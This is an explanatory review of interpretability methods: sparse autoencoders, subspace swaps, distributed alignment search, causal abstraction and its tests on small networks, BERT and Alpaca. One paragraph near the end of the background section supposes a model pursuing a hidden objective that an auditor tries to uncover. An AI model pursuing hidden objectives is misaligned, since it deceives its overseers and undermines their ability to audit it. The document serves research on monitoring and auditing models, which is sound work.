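# Finding concepts in neural networks as subspaces and causal variables, without a feature dictionary

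## Background: locating one concept without listing every feature

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number it produces along the way, but the numbers come without meanings, and a language model produces a great many of them for each word it processes. One approach is to list everything the network represents. Another, which relies on the same geometry, is to pick a single concept, such as whether a statement is true, look for the part of the network's internal state that represents it, and test the finding by experiment.

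### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting models by editing their internal states, gives the usual description, in which the model turns each token into a list of numbers and each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, it has 768 entries. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running activation vector called the residual stream.

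An activation vector with three entries, such as h = (1, 2, 1), is enough to show the geometry. A direction is a vector of length one, such as a₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The value of h along a₂ is their dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Another direction, a₁ = (1, 0, 0), is at right angles to a₂, and h has the value 1 along it. All the combinations of a₁ and a₂, in any amounts, form a subspace, in this case a plane. The pair a₁, a₂ is a basis of that plane, a set of axes for describing points in it. The plane has infinitely many other bases, because turning both axes by the same angle within the plane gives another pair that describes the same points with different coordinates.

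The individual neurons, which are the entries of the vector, form one basis among many, and there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with that basis. Neurons often help represent several concepts at once, an observation that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) traces to work from the 1980s.

### The promise of a full list

If neurons are the wrong units, there may be better ones. A feature dictionary is an attempt to list them. It is a fixed, global set of directions, each with its own meaning, such that every activation vector at a layer is a sum of just a few of them. With a good dictionary, an analyst could look up what a network represents without having to guess it beforehand.

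The usual tool for building one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that runs on the activations of the model under study:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder on the upper line turns h into a much longer list f, in which the function σ leaves most entries at zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by a learned direction, a column of W_dec, and sums the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f), where S(f) penalises too much activity in f and λ sets the penalty's weight. Training uses no labels, so people or other language models work out afterwards what each entry means from the texts that activate it.

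Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether such a dictionary could be a unique and complete list of features, with no entry that splits into simpler ones. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and used two more on Google's Gemma 2 2B. To check completeness, they inserted entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these entries improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, which showed that it had been incomplete. For example, the 1,536-entry dictionary has an entry for the phrase "make sure", but the 768-entry dictionary has nothing close to it.

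Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a large SAE to check whether its entries split into simpler ones. An entry for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, astronomy, things related to Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The second SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the large SAE's directions, so the decomposition is far from exact. But the penalty on activity is a good reason to expect entries that combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six dictionary entries cover them all, but a blue square activates two. With nine entries, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one, so the penalty favours the combined entries once the dictionary has room. Making the dictionary larger therefore adds missing concepts but also fuses others. Leask and colleagues conclude that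 no single size gives the canonical list, though they tested only two language models and none of the very large dictionaries. They still consider SAEs useful.

The entries in an SAE's dictionary depend on its random starting weights as well as on the dictionary's size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They counted two entries as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. By that rule, about 52% of the entries came back in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. Longer training lowered the unstable share but did not eliminate it. The unstable entries also mattered less, since deleting them did little harm to the reconstructions or to GPT-2's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field,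 reports lower stability, with often fewer than half of the features staying the same from one seed to another. The exact share depends heavily on the matching rule and the type of SAE. In the GPT-2 experiment, an older design with a softer sparsity penalty had hardly any unstable entries, but its reconstructions were worse.

Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation vector can have more than one description. If the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1.6, 0.8) equals both 1.6 times (1, 0) plus 0.8 times (0, 1), and (1, 0) plus (0.6, 0.8). Both descriptions are exact and use two entries. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved more generally that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but switch on different entries. They also proposed changes to the SAE to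 address this. On synthetic data, their most elaborate SAE chose almost identical entries from run to run. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the overlap in active entries was about 40% for a standard SAE and 63% for the best variant, while the most elaborate one fell slightly below the standard SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, those that appear in some SAE runs but not others, together occupy roughly the same subspace in every run, even though the individual directions differ. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a common plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but each run found a different set of axes for the 20 in the plane. This suggests that a subspace can be more stable than any one direction inside it, although, as they note, it does not prove that every unstable feature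 in a real model arises this way.

### Swapping a subspace

A single concept can be located without a feature dictionary by finding a subspace that carries it. Researchers test the subspace by copying its contents from one input's activations into another's, a swap that takes one line of algebra. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace by gradient descent.

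Let h_base be the activation vector on the input being run (the base input), and h_source the vector at the same place on another input (the source input). Put k directions that span the subspace into the columns of a matrix A. The columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two are at right angles. Then P = AAᵀ is the projector onto the subspace: Aᵀ reads off a vector's k values, and A turns those values back into a vector. The swap replaces h_base with

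h' = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

The network then continues computing from h'. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) writes the same operation as P h_source + (I − P) h_base, where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the part of the source vector inside the subspace, and the second is the part of the base vector perpendicular to it.

With the plane from above, let h_base = (1, 2, 1) and h_source = (3, 7, 1). The base has the values 1 and 2 along a₁ and a₂, and the source has 3 and 5. The formula gives h' = (3, 3.8, 3.4), which has the source's values, 3 and 5, along a₁ and a₂. Along (0, 0.8, −0.6), the direction perpendicular to the plane, the base has the value 1 and the source has 5, and h' keeps the base's value of 1.

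Now describe the same plane with other axes. Any rotation of the axes within the subspace replaces A with AQ, where Q is a k × k rotation matrix, and for every rotation QQᵀ = I. So

(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ = P

Rotating the basis within the subspace changes neither the projector P nor h'. In the example, one such rotation gives the base the coordinates 2.2 and 0.4 and the source 5.8 and 0.6, and the swap still produces (3, 3.8, 3.4). *Prior Directions* (2026) notes the same invariance for its own edits to activations, which also stay the same when a basis vector's sign is flipped or the basis is reordered. The method is basis-free in exactly this sense. Two SAEs with different axes for the same plane have different features but determine the same P.

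The freedom to choose axes applies only inside a subspace. It doesn't guarantee that only one subspace would pass the test, or that the analyst has chosen the right number of dimensions. The result also depends on what the swap holds fixed outside the subspace. For example, suppose the subspace is the horizontal axis in two dimensions, the base is (1, 2) and the source is (3, 5). The formula holds the vertical part fixed and gives (3, 2). But if each vector is instead split into a horizontal part and a part along the diagonal (1, 1), swapping the horizontal part and keeping the base's diagonal part gives (0, 2). Both swaps use the same subspace, but the first moves the base to the right and the second moves it to the left. Standard DAS uses rotations, which make the fixed part perpendicular to the swapped part. This is a convention, and networks don't necessarily separate their concepts at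 right angles.

### Reading a concept and testing it

Researchers can look for a concept with less compute by training a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the concept from activation vectors. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. For example, two neurons in a layer might both track whether a sentence is in the past tense, while everything downstream depends only on the first. A probe on the second neuron would be perfectly accurate, even though changing that neuron would not affect the network's output.

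An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the information in some part of its computation. It runs the network on the base input with that part set to the value it takes on the source input. The swap formula does this for a subspace. Many papers call this technique activation patching. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the inserted values are always ones that the network reaches on some actual input. With a subspace, though, combining the source's component in the subspace with the rest of the base's vector can give a vector that no input would produce.

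To say whether an intervention worked, one needs a prediction, and that comes from a high-level causal model: a small algorithm, drawn as variables and arrows, that might describe what the network does. Consider a network that continues "The key" with "is" and "The keys" with "are". A plausible high-level causal model has one intermediate quantity, or causal variable, namely whether the subject is plural, and that variable alone determines the verb. Putting the source's value of the variable into the base run should therefore produce the source's verb. Suppose a candidate subspace gives these results on four pairs of inputs:

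| Base input | Source input | Predicted verb | Network's verb after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | The dogs | are | are |
| The dogs | The lamp | is | is |
| The key | The lamp | is | is |
| The lamps | The key | is | are |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level causal model's prediction. Here it is three out of four, or 75%. If it were 100% over all possible interventions of this kind, the causal model would be a causal abstraction of the network, roughly a faithful simplification of how it works.

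An IIA score means little unless you know which pairs were tested. "The key" and "The lamp" are both singular, so that pair counts as correct even if the swap has no effect. A useless subspace would score 25% on this table, and 100% on a table made up only of such pairs. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that when base and source are the same input, IIA is just the ordinary accuracy of matching outputs.

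### The assumption of linearity

Looking for concepts in subspaces assumes some form of the linear representation hypothesis. This hypothesis says that a network's activation vector is a sum of directions that each encode one concept, so a linear map can read off a concept's value and simple vector arithmetic can change it. There is evidence against its strict form. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, represents concepts that vary by degrees. The days of the week lie on a loop, and colours lie on a curved surface. When the researchers moved an activation step by step from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to that of "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers also shifted smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour. The paper also gives these curved shapes as one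 reason sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are unstable, since many different sets of directions can cover the same curve equally well.

Swapping whole subspaces works better than searching for single directions when a concept is laid out in a loop. A loop fits inside a plane, so swapping the plane carries over the position on the loop, whatever the axes. The method still needs the concept to occupy a subspace that a linear projection can separate from the rest. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues worry that even this requirement is too restrictive, and they cite simple recurrent networks whose "onion" representations no rotation can separate. Their theory allows any invertible map in place of a rotation.

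The choice between the two approaches matters in practice for AI safety. Someone who wants to monitor whether a model has computed a particular quantity correctly, or to suppress a trait they can already name, can specify the causal variable and search for it. An auditor who suspects a model of pursuing a hidden objective but doesn't know what it is can't specify a variable, though even an unstable list of features might suggest a candidate. Which safety tasks need the full list, rather than one well-located concept?

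## A small network that computes AND: how distributed alignment search works

In the paper that introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), Geiger and colleagues use a running example small enough to show every step, a network with two hidden neurons. The network takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and computes the logical operation AND, answering "true" only if both are true. It gets all four cases right, but copying a single neuron's value from its run on one pair of inputs into its run on another can produce an answer that the AND algorithm doesn't predict.

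### Swapping one neuron

The hidden neurons compute

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and the network answers "true" if O = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. Since cos 20° is about 0.94 and sin 20° about 0.34, the four inputs give these values:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
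| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The high-level causal model has two causal variables, V₁ and V₂, which copy the first and second inputs. Its output is V₁ AND V₂. The first input has the larger weight in h₁ and the second has the larger weight in h₂, so a natural guess is that h₁ holds V₁ and h₂ holds V₂.

We can test the guess by swapping V₁, with (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input. In the causal model, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the prediction is "true". In the network, h₁ takes the source's value of 0.60 while h₂ keeps the base's value of 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

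Swapping h₁ gives the wrong output on only this one of the 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and swapping h₂ also fails on just one pair. The IIA for each is therefore 15 out of 16, or about 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a swap that changed nothing would score 75% on the same pairs.

### Turning the axes

The guess fails because the network's weights rotate the input by 20°, so that each neuron holds a mixture of x₁ and x₂. Reading the hidden vector along axes turned by the same angle undoes the mixing:

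y₁ = h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20° = x₁

y₂ = −h₁ sin 20° + h₂ cos 20° = x₂

We can now repeat the test in the rotated coordinates, where the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying y₁ from the source changes the base's coordinates to (1, 1). Rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, so the output is 0.08 and the answer is "true", as the causal model predicts. All the other swaps work too, so IIA is 100%. The network has the same weights as before, and only the coordinates used for the swap have changed. The first rotated axis is the direction (0.94, 0.34), so a swap along it changes both neurons.

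Angles other than 20° also work. All 16 pairs still come out right for both variables if the first axis is anywhere between about 14° and 23° from the axis of h₁ and the second axis is at right angles to it. A range of angles works because the answer depends only on whether O is above zero. So even in a network this small, a perfect score narrows down the direction but doesn't determine it exactly.

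### What causal abstraction requires

The swaps test for a relation called constructive causal abstraction. Its definition starts from an alignment between the network L and the high-level causal model H. An alignment gives each high-level variable X its own set of low-level variables, Π_X, and a function τ_X that maps their values to a value of X. In the rotated AND network, the set for V₁ contains only y₁, and the function maps 1 to true and 0 to false.

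Write L_{I←i}(x) for the complete state of the network when it runs on input x with some of its variables, I, forced to the values i. H is a constructive abstraction of L under the alignment if, for every input x and every intervention I ← i,

τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

Both sides give a high-level result. On the left, you intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate its state into high-level terms. On the right, you translate the input and the intervention first, then run the small algorithm. The abstraction holds if the two results always match. With the unrotated neurons, the base input (0, 1), and h₁ set to 0.60, the left side gives "false" and the right side gives "true". This counterexample rules out an exact abstraction under that alignment.

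"Every intervention" needs a qualification, because someone could set y₁ to 0.5, which translates as neither true nor false. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues leave the translation undefined for such values. When the alignment comes from interchange interventions, only values that the network produces on some input have a translation.

Researchers can check every case when the problem is small enough. *Causal Abstraction* includes a hand-built network that compares shapes and has 81 possible inputs. That gives 6,561 base-source pairs for swapping one variable, and 531,441 combinations for swapping two variables from two separate sources. The accompanying code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so researchers test a sample and report the IIA.

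An abstraction can also discard detail. The theory divides any alignment into three operations: leaving out some low-level variables, merging several variables into one, and merging many values into one. In the shape network, four neurons merge into a single variable, their continuous values merge into "true" and "false", and the algorithm leaves out the neurons in later layers.

### The search, step by step

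The correct rotation angle for the AND network was easy to find because its designers had chosen the weights. In a trained network, nobody knows the angle in advance, so DAS finds it by gradient descent.

1. The analyst writes down a high-level causal model that solves the task, and picks the causal variable to look for.
2. The analyst chooses a site, meaning a layer and (in a language model) a token position, and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
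3. A program draws pairs of base and source inputs. If the causal model has several variables, some examples have a separate source for each.
4. The program runs the causal model on each base with the variable set to its value on the source. The result becomes the label for that pair, even where it's the wrong answer for the base input itself.
5. The network runs on both inputs. The program multiplies both activation vectors by an orthogonal matrix R, copies the first k coordinates from source to base, multiplies by the inverse of R, and lets the network finish.
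6. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss, and steps 5 and 6 repeat.
7. The analyst measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

An orthogonal matrix changes the axes but keeps all lengths and angles. For one variable, the swap in step 5 is the projector formula from the previous section, with the first k rows of R as the directions that span the subspace. For several variables it becomes

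h' = R⁻¹(Proj₀ R h_base + Proj₁ R h_source1 + Proj₂ R h_source2 + …)

where each Proj keeps the coordinates of one subspace and sets the others to zero. Proj₀ keeps whatever belongs to none of the variables, and that part comes from the base.

The loss is the sum, over all the examples, of the cross-entropy between the network's output after the swap and the label:

Loss(R) = Σ −log p(label | base, sources, R)

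Here p is the probability that the network gives to the label. An example adds 0.69 to the loss when p is 0.5 and only 0.11 when p is 0.9.

IIA would be a poor guide for gradient descent, because a small turn of the axes usually leaves every answer the same. The loss is instead based on the network's output, which changes smoothly. In the AND example, as the first axis turns from 0° towards 20°, the output on the failing pair climbs steadily from −0.26 to 0.08. The loss falls long before the answer flips, which happens when the output crosses zero at about 14°.

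DAS learns only the matrix R, and the network's weights stay frozen. A person has to supply the causal model, the site, the number of dimensions (which later versions choose automatically) and a way to generate suitable pairs. The restriction to rotations is also a choice. DAS returns the best rotation it can find for any hypothesis, good or bad, so the scores are most informative when used to compare different causal models on the same network.

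Before DAS, researchers tested groups of neurons one by one. For a layer of 32 neurons, Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing every group of 16 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. DAS took 502 seconds. However, the size of R grows with the square of the number of activations. R has about 260,000 entries for a 512-entry vector, but would need 15.4 billion to cover all the token positions of BERT, an early language model from Google. One way to reduce this is to learn only the directions of the subspace, which takes about 1,000 numbers for two dimensions out of 512.

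### Equal pairs and entailed words

The same paper applies DAS to two trained networks. The first determines whether two pairs of objects share the same relation, written (w = x) = (y = z). The correct output is "true" for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does. It is "false" for (A, B, C, C), where only the second pair matches. Psychologists have long used this task to study relational reasoning. The network has three layers and receives each object as a random vector. After training on 1.92 million examples, it was correct on the training data and on objects it had never seen.

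Three high-level causal models were candidate explanations of the network, and all three solve the task perfectly. The first computes both equalities and then compares them. The second computes only the left equality and does everything else in the last step. The third only carries forward the identity of the first object.

The second network is a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence entails another. The sentences come from MoNLI, a dataset that Geiger, Richardson and Potts built for *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) by replacing one word of a sentence with a more general or more specific one. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments".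 A short algorithm solves the whole dataset by checking whether the swapped word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, and reversing the result if the sentences contain "not".

DAS searched the vector of the special token that BERT's classifier uses to produce its answer. The main causal model had two true-or-false variables, one for negation and one for the entailment between the two words. Each alternative model had only one variable, either the entailment or the identity of one word.

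The table gives the best IIA for each causal model, in the first layer of the equality network and the ninth layer of BERT. The last column comes from a further test, explained below.

| Network | Both variables | One relation only | Identity of one item | Identity inside the relation's subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 100% | 99% | 52% | 51% |
| Entailment | 100% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

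These scores are for the pairs used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three runs from different starting points. An appendix also tracks scores on unseen pairs. Chance is about 50% because the labels are balanced. Scores were much lower when using individual neurons instead of learned directions. In the equality network, the best group of neighbouring neurons reached 60%, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest one that keeps to the neurons' own axes gave 73%. In BERT, the same replacement gave 51%.

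The score also depended on the layer. In the 16-neuron version of the equality network, the score for both equalities fell from 100% in the first layer to 57% in the second and 50% in the third. Presumably the network had by then combined the two relations into its answer, so they could no longer be swapped separately.

As a check on the method, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which got the equality task right only half the time. When these networks were small, no rotation improved on chance. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, IIA rose. Geiger and colleagues take the result as evidence that DAS cannot create an entirely new behaviour out of random structure. But it also means that, with a large enough hidden layer, DAS can partly succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

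### A perfect score for the wrong variable

Both networks scored 100%, but the last column of the table suggests that only one of them stores the relation that the causal model describes. To get the results in that column, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation, so that the subspace for the relation stayed fixed. They then learned a second rotation inside that subspace and tested whether half of the subspace carried the identity of a single item.

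In the equality network, this search did no better than chance, so the subspace appears to encode whether two objects are equal without encoding the objects themselves. In BERT, the search reached 98% accuracy, which showed that the subspace stored each of the two words, although it had looked like a single variable for "the first word entails the second".

The first test missed this because it swapped the whole subspace. Suppose the subspace holds the words "dog" and "animal", and later layers compute that one entails the other. The swap brings in both of the source's words, so the later layers compute the source's entailment relation, and the output is what the causal model predicts. More generally, let a variable V be some function f(A, B) of two quantities. If a subspace stores A and B, and the rest of the network applies f, then swapping the subspace always has the same effect on the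 output as swapping V. No number of such swaps can show whether the subspace stores V itself or only A and B.

Swapping half the subspace can show whether it stores the two words separately or stores only "true" or "false". For example, suppose the base has "dog" and "animal", without negation, and the source's second word is "poodle". If the subspace stores the words separately, copying only the half for the second word gives the network "dog" and "poodle", so its answer should change from "entails" to "neutral". If the subspace stored only "true" or "false", neither half could contain "poodle".

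A perfect IIA on every pair therefore shows that a subspace carries enough information to determine the variable's value, and that the network uses it as the causal model predicts. It doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable at that point. The finer test checks for that, but it is better at exposing a false explanation than at confirming a true one, because gradient descent can miss a subspace that exists. In the equality network, the search also looked only for the identity of the first object. Still, a search for the same information across the whole layer also stayed near chance, which supports the view that the layer represents the relation itself rather than the first object's identity.

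### From two levels of description to subspaces

The theory behind these tests began outside interpretability, with the question of when two causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail. A gas, for example, can be described as a collection of molecules or as a volume with a temperature and a pressure. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues defined an exact transformation, in which interventions on the detailed model match interventions on the coarser one and lead to the same results. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern added constructive abstraction, a stricter definition that also requires each high-level variable to have its own cluster of low-level variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues trace the underlying idea back at least to a 1994 paper by Iwasaki and Simon.

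Neural networks suit this theory unusually well because a researcher can set every activation exactly, whereas nobody can set the position of every molecule in a gas. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used interchange interventions on BERT. Before training on their negated examples, the model was right on 94.4% of the sentence pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was evidently treating both kinds alike. After extra training, it reached 90.0% on new negated pairs. The interventions suggested that it then followed the entailment-and-negation algorithm, at least on large subsets of the data.

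A year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, connected such swaps to constructive abstraction and turned them into a general method. They illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. If the network first computes x + y at some location, then running it on (1, 2, 3) with that location's value taken from a run on (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They also tested two language networks on a harder entailment dataset. The BERT-based one got 88% of the answers right and partly matched the proposed algorithm. The other, an LSTM, which is an older type of network, got 46% right and showed no such match.

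All this work matched variables with whole vectors or with separate groups of neurons. DAS removed that limit in 2023, but it did not fit the existing definitions. An ordinary intervention overwrites a neuron completely, whereas swapping a subspace changes part of a neuron's value and leaves the rest dependent on the base input. *Causal Abstraction*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, extends the theory to cover such swaps. It translates the network into new coordinates with an invertible map, then applies the older definition there. As with ordinary interventions, setting two different variables in the new coordinates must give the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice must leave only the second value. Swaps of perpendicular subspaces meet both conditions.

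Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write that the field still has no unified formalism and no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. They restate the main versions in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics about structure and composition. They also propose a stricter version, which requires each mechanism of the algorithm, not only the outcome of each intervention, to correspond to some part of the network.

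### Training a network to fit an algorithm

DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and looks for the subspace that fits the algorithm. An earlier method, interchange intervention training, uses the same kind of loss but fixes the location of each variable and changes the weights. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it on another AND network, which gets all four inputs right but fails on 6 of 32 swaps, for an IIA of 81.25%. A single gradient update on one failing pair raises the IIA to 100% without changing the four ordinary answers. The paper also proves that if the loss over all pairs reaches zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

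This lets researchers build in a structure that experts already trust. For instance, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to networks that predict glucose levels in patients with type 1 diabetes. But when *Causal Abstraction* came out in May 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no state-of-the-art model with an architecture or a training loss designed around interpretability.

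## Alpaca judging a price: the method in a large language model

The networks in the previous section were small or trained for a single task. Later in 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had introduced DAS, used it in *Interpretability at Scale* to look for the algorithm behind one simple skill in Alpaca, without changing the model. Alpaca is a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters, which a Stanford team made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions.

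The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts, and then gives a price. With bounds of 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, the right answer is "Yes" for 3.50 and "No" for 9.50. Wu and colleagues kept the bounds 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes otherwise. Within these limits it was right 85% of the time. The researchers had trouble finding even a simple task that worked, since the several open models they tested mostly failed at mathematics, logic and coding problems. Asking whether a price is above 2.50 would have been easier, but that task has no intermediate step to look for.

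### Four hypotheses about one skill

Wu and colleagues wrote down four high-level causal models:

| Hypothesis | Causal variable | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Is the price above the lower bound? | Check the upper bound |
| Both bounds | Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | Answer "Yes" if both are true |
| Midpoint | The point halfway between the bounds | Compare the price's distance from it with half the interval's width |
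| Interval | The two bounds as a pair | Check whether the price lies between them |

All four hypotheses solve the task perfectly, so their predictions for Alpaca differ only after a swap. Suppose the base has a price of 1.50 and bounds of 2.50 and 7.50, and the source has a price of 9.50 and bounds of 3.50 and 8.50. The right answer to both is "No". Under the lower-bound hypothesis, the swap copies the fact that the source's price is above its lower bound. The base's price is below its upper bound, so the predicted answer becomes "Yes". Under the interval hypothesis, the swap copies the bounds 3.50 and 8.50. The base's price of 1.50 is outside them, so the predicted answer is still "No".

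### Learning the size of the subspace

Standard DAS requires the analyst to choose the number of dimensions, k, before training. Alpaca's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so trying every k would mean training thousands of rotations at every site. Trying only a few values takes less compute but could miss the right one. Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation.

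The rotation gives each activation vector a new list of coordinates, numbered from 1 to 4,096. Since training can turn the axes freely, it can gather the directions that matter into one block of neighbouring coordinates. The only remaining question is where the block begins and ends. Boundless DAS gives coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1:

mᵢ = sigmoid((i − a)/β) · sigmoid((b − i)/β)

Here a and b are the edges of the block, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The list of weights m is called the boundary mask, and the swap becomes

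h' = R⁻¹((1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. A coordinate with weight 1 comes entirely from the source, and one with weight 0 entirely from the base.

The temperature β sets how blurred the block's edges are. Suppose the block runs from 0 to 300. Training starts with β = 50, which gives coordinate 290 a weight of about 0.55 and coordinate 310 a weight of about 0.45, so both are mixtures of base and source. By the end, β is 0.1 and the weights are 1 and 0. The early blur makes the block's size learnable, because moving a blurred edge slightly changes many weights a little and so changes the loss, which gives gradient descent a direction to move the edge, whereas moving a sharp edge slightly would usually change nothing. After training, the program rounds every weight to 0 or 1, so the reported IIA comes from ordinary swaps.

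In a sample of 100 training runs, the successful ones converged to blocks covering 5–10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. Their IIA held steady as the block shrank. In the unsuccessful runs, the block shrank to nothing.

### What the swaps found

Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token position from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. As a control, they also searched the token just before the price, where Alpaca can't yet have compared anything. They trained each alignment on 20,000 pairs and scored it on 1,000 others. The table gives the best IIA at any site, next to the approximate score of a random rotation.

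| Hypothesis | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both bounds | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca is right 85% of the time, and its mistakes limit how high IIA can go, although a swap sometimes corrects one. Scores of 0.86 and 0.90 are therefore about as high as a correct hypothesis could achieve. The lower-bound and both-bounds hypotheses are compatible, since dropping one variable from the second gives the first.

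High IIA scores clustered in a few places, including layer 10, a token or two after the price. Scores fell at the next few positions and rose again at the final token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca finishes the comparisons soon after reading the price and later copies the results to the position where it produces its answer.

As with the entailment subspace in BERT, though, these swaps can't show whether layer 10 holds the result of the comparison or just the price and the lower bound, which later layers would then compare.

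### Changed prompts and a random network

A rotation with millions of adjustable numbers might fit quirks of its training examples. To check for this, Wu and colleagues froze the alignments and changed the task. An alignment trained with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 with those bounds and 0.95 with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. The both-bounds hypothesis still had an IIA of 0.83 when irrelevant sentences preceded the prompt, and also when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. In the True/False test, IIA dropped noticeably only at the last token in the top layers, where Alpaca had presumably begun to turn the result into a particular word.

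They also tested 1,000 inputs that Alpaca gets wrong. IIA was still 0.71, and the same sites tended to score well. Alpaca seems to use the same mechanism when it fails, and perhaps only narrowly misses the right answer.

The most useful control was a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. Boundless DAS still reached an IIA of up to 69% in its first layer. Always giving the most common label would have scored 66%, so the alignment probably just pushed the model towards one word. Another search made the random model favour the words "dog" and "give". But the alignment found for the price task scored 0% on every changed version of the task and 0% on a model with different random weights, so the transfer tests are an important part of the evidence about Alpaca.

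Boundless DAS removed only one of the manual choices. People still picked the layers, the token positions and the four algorithms. Each alignment took about 1.5 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and the whole study took about two weeks on 16 of them. Searching ten token positions jointly would have needed a rotation matrix with 1.6 billion entries, too many for the hardware. A failed search is hard to interpret, because the variable might be stored in a nonlinear form, or nobody might have proposed the right algorithm.

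### Choosing the position and the layer

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated the choice of token position with a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output configures another computation. The hypernetwork receives a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and the target model's activations on the base and source inputs. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and the option of leaving each base token unchanged. For the base input "Vienna is in" and the source input "I love Paris", it might pair the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris".

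The hypernetwork also outputs a vector v, which adjusts a shared set of directions to suit the concept:

H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

This is a reflection, which preserves lengths and angles, so the adjusted directions stay orthonormal. During training, the pairings are weighted mixtures of tokens. At test time, the program forces each token to have at most one partner.

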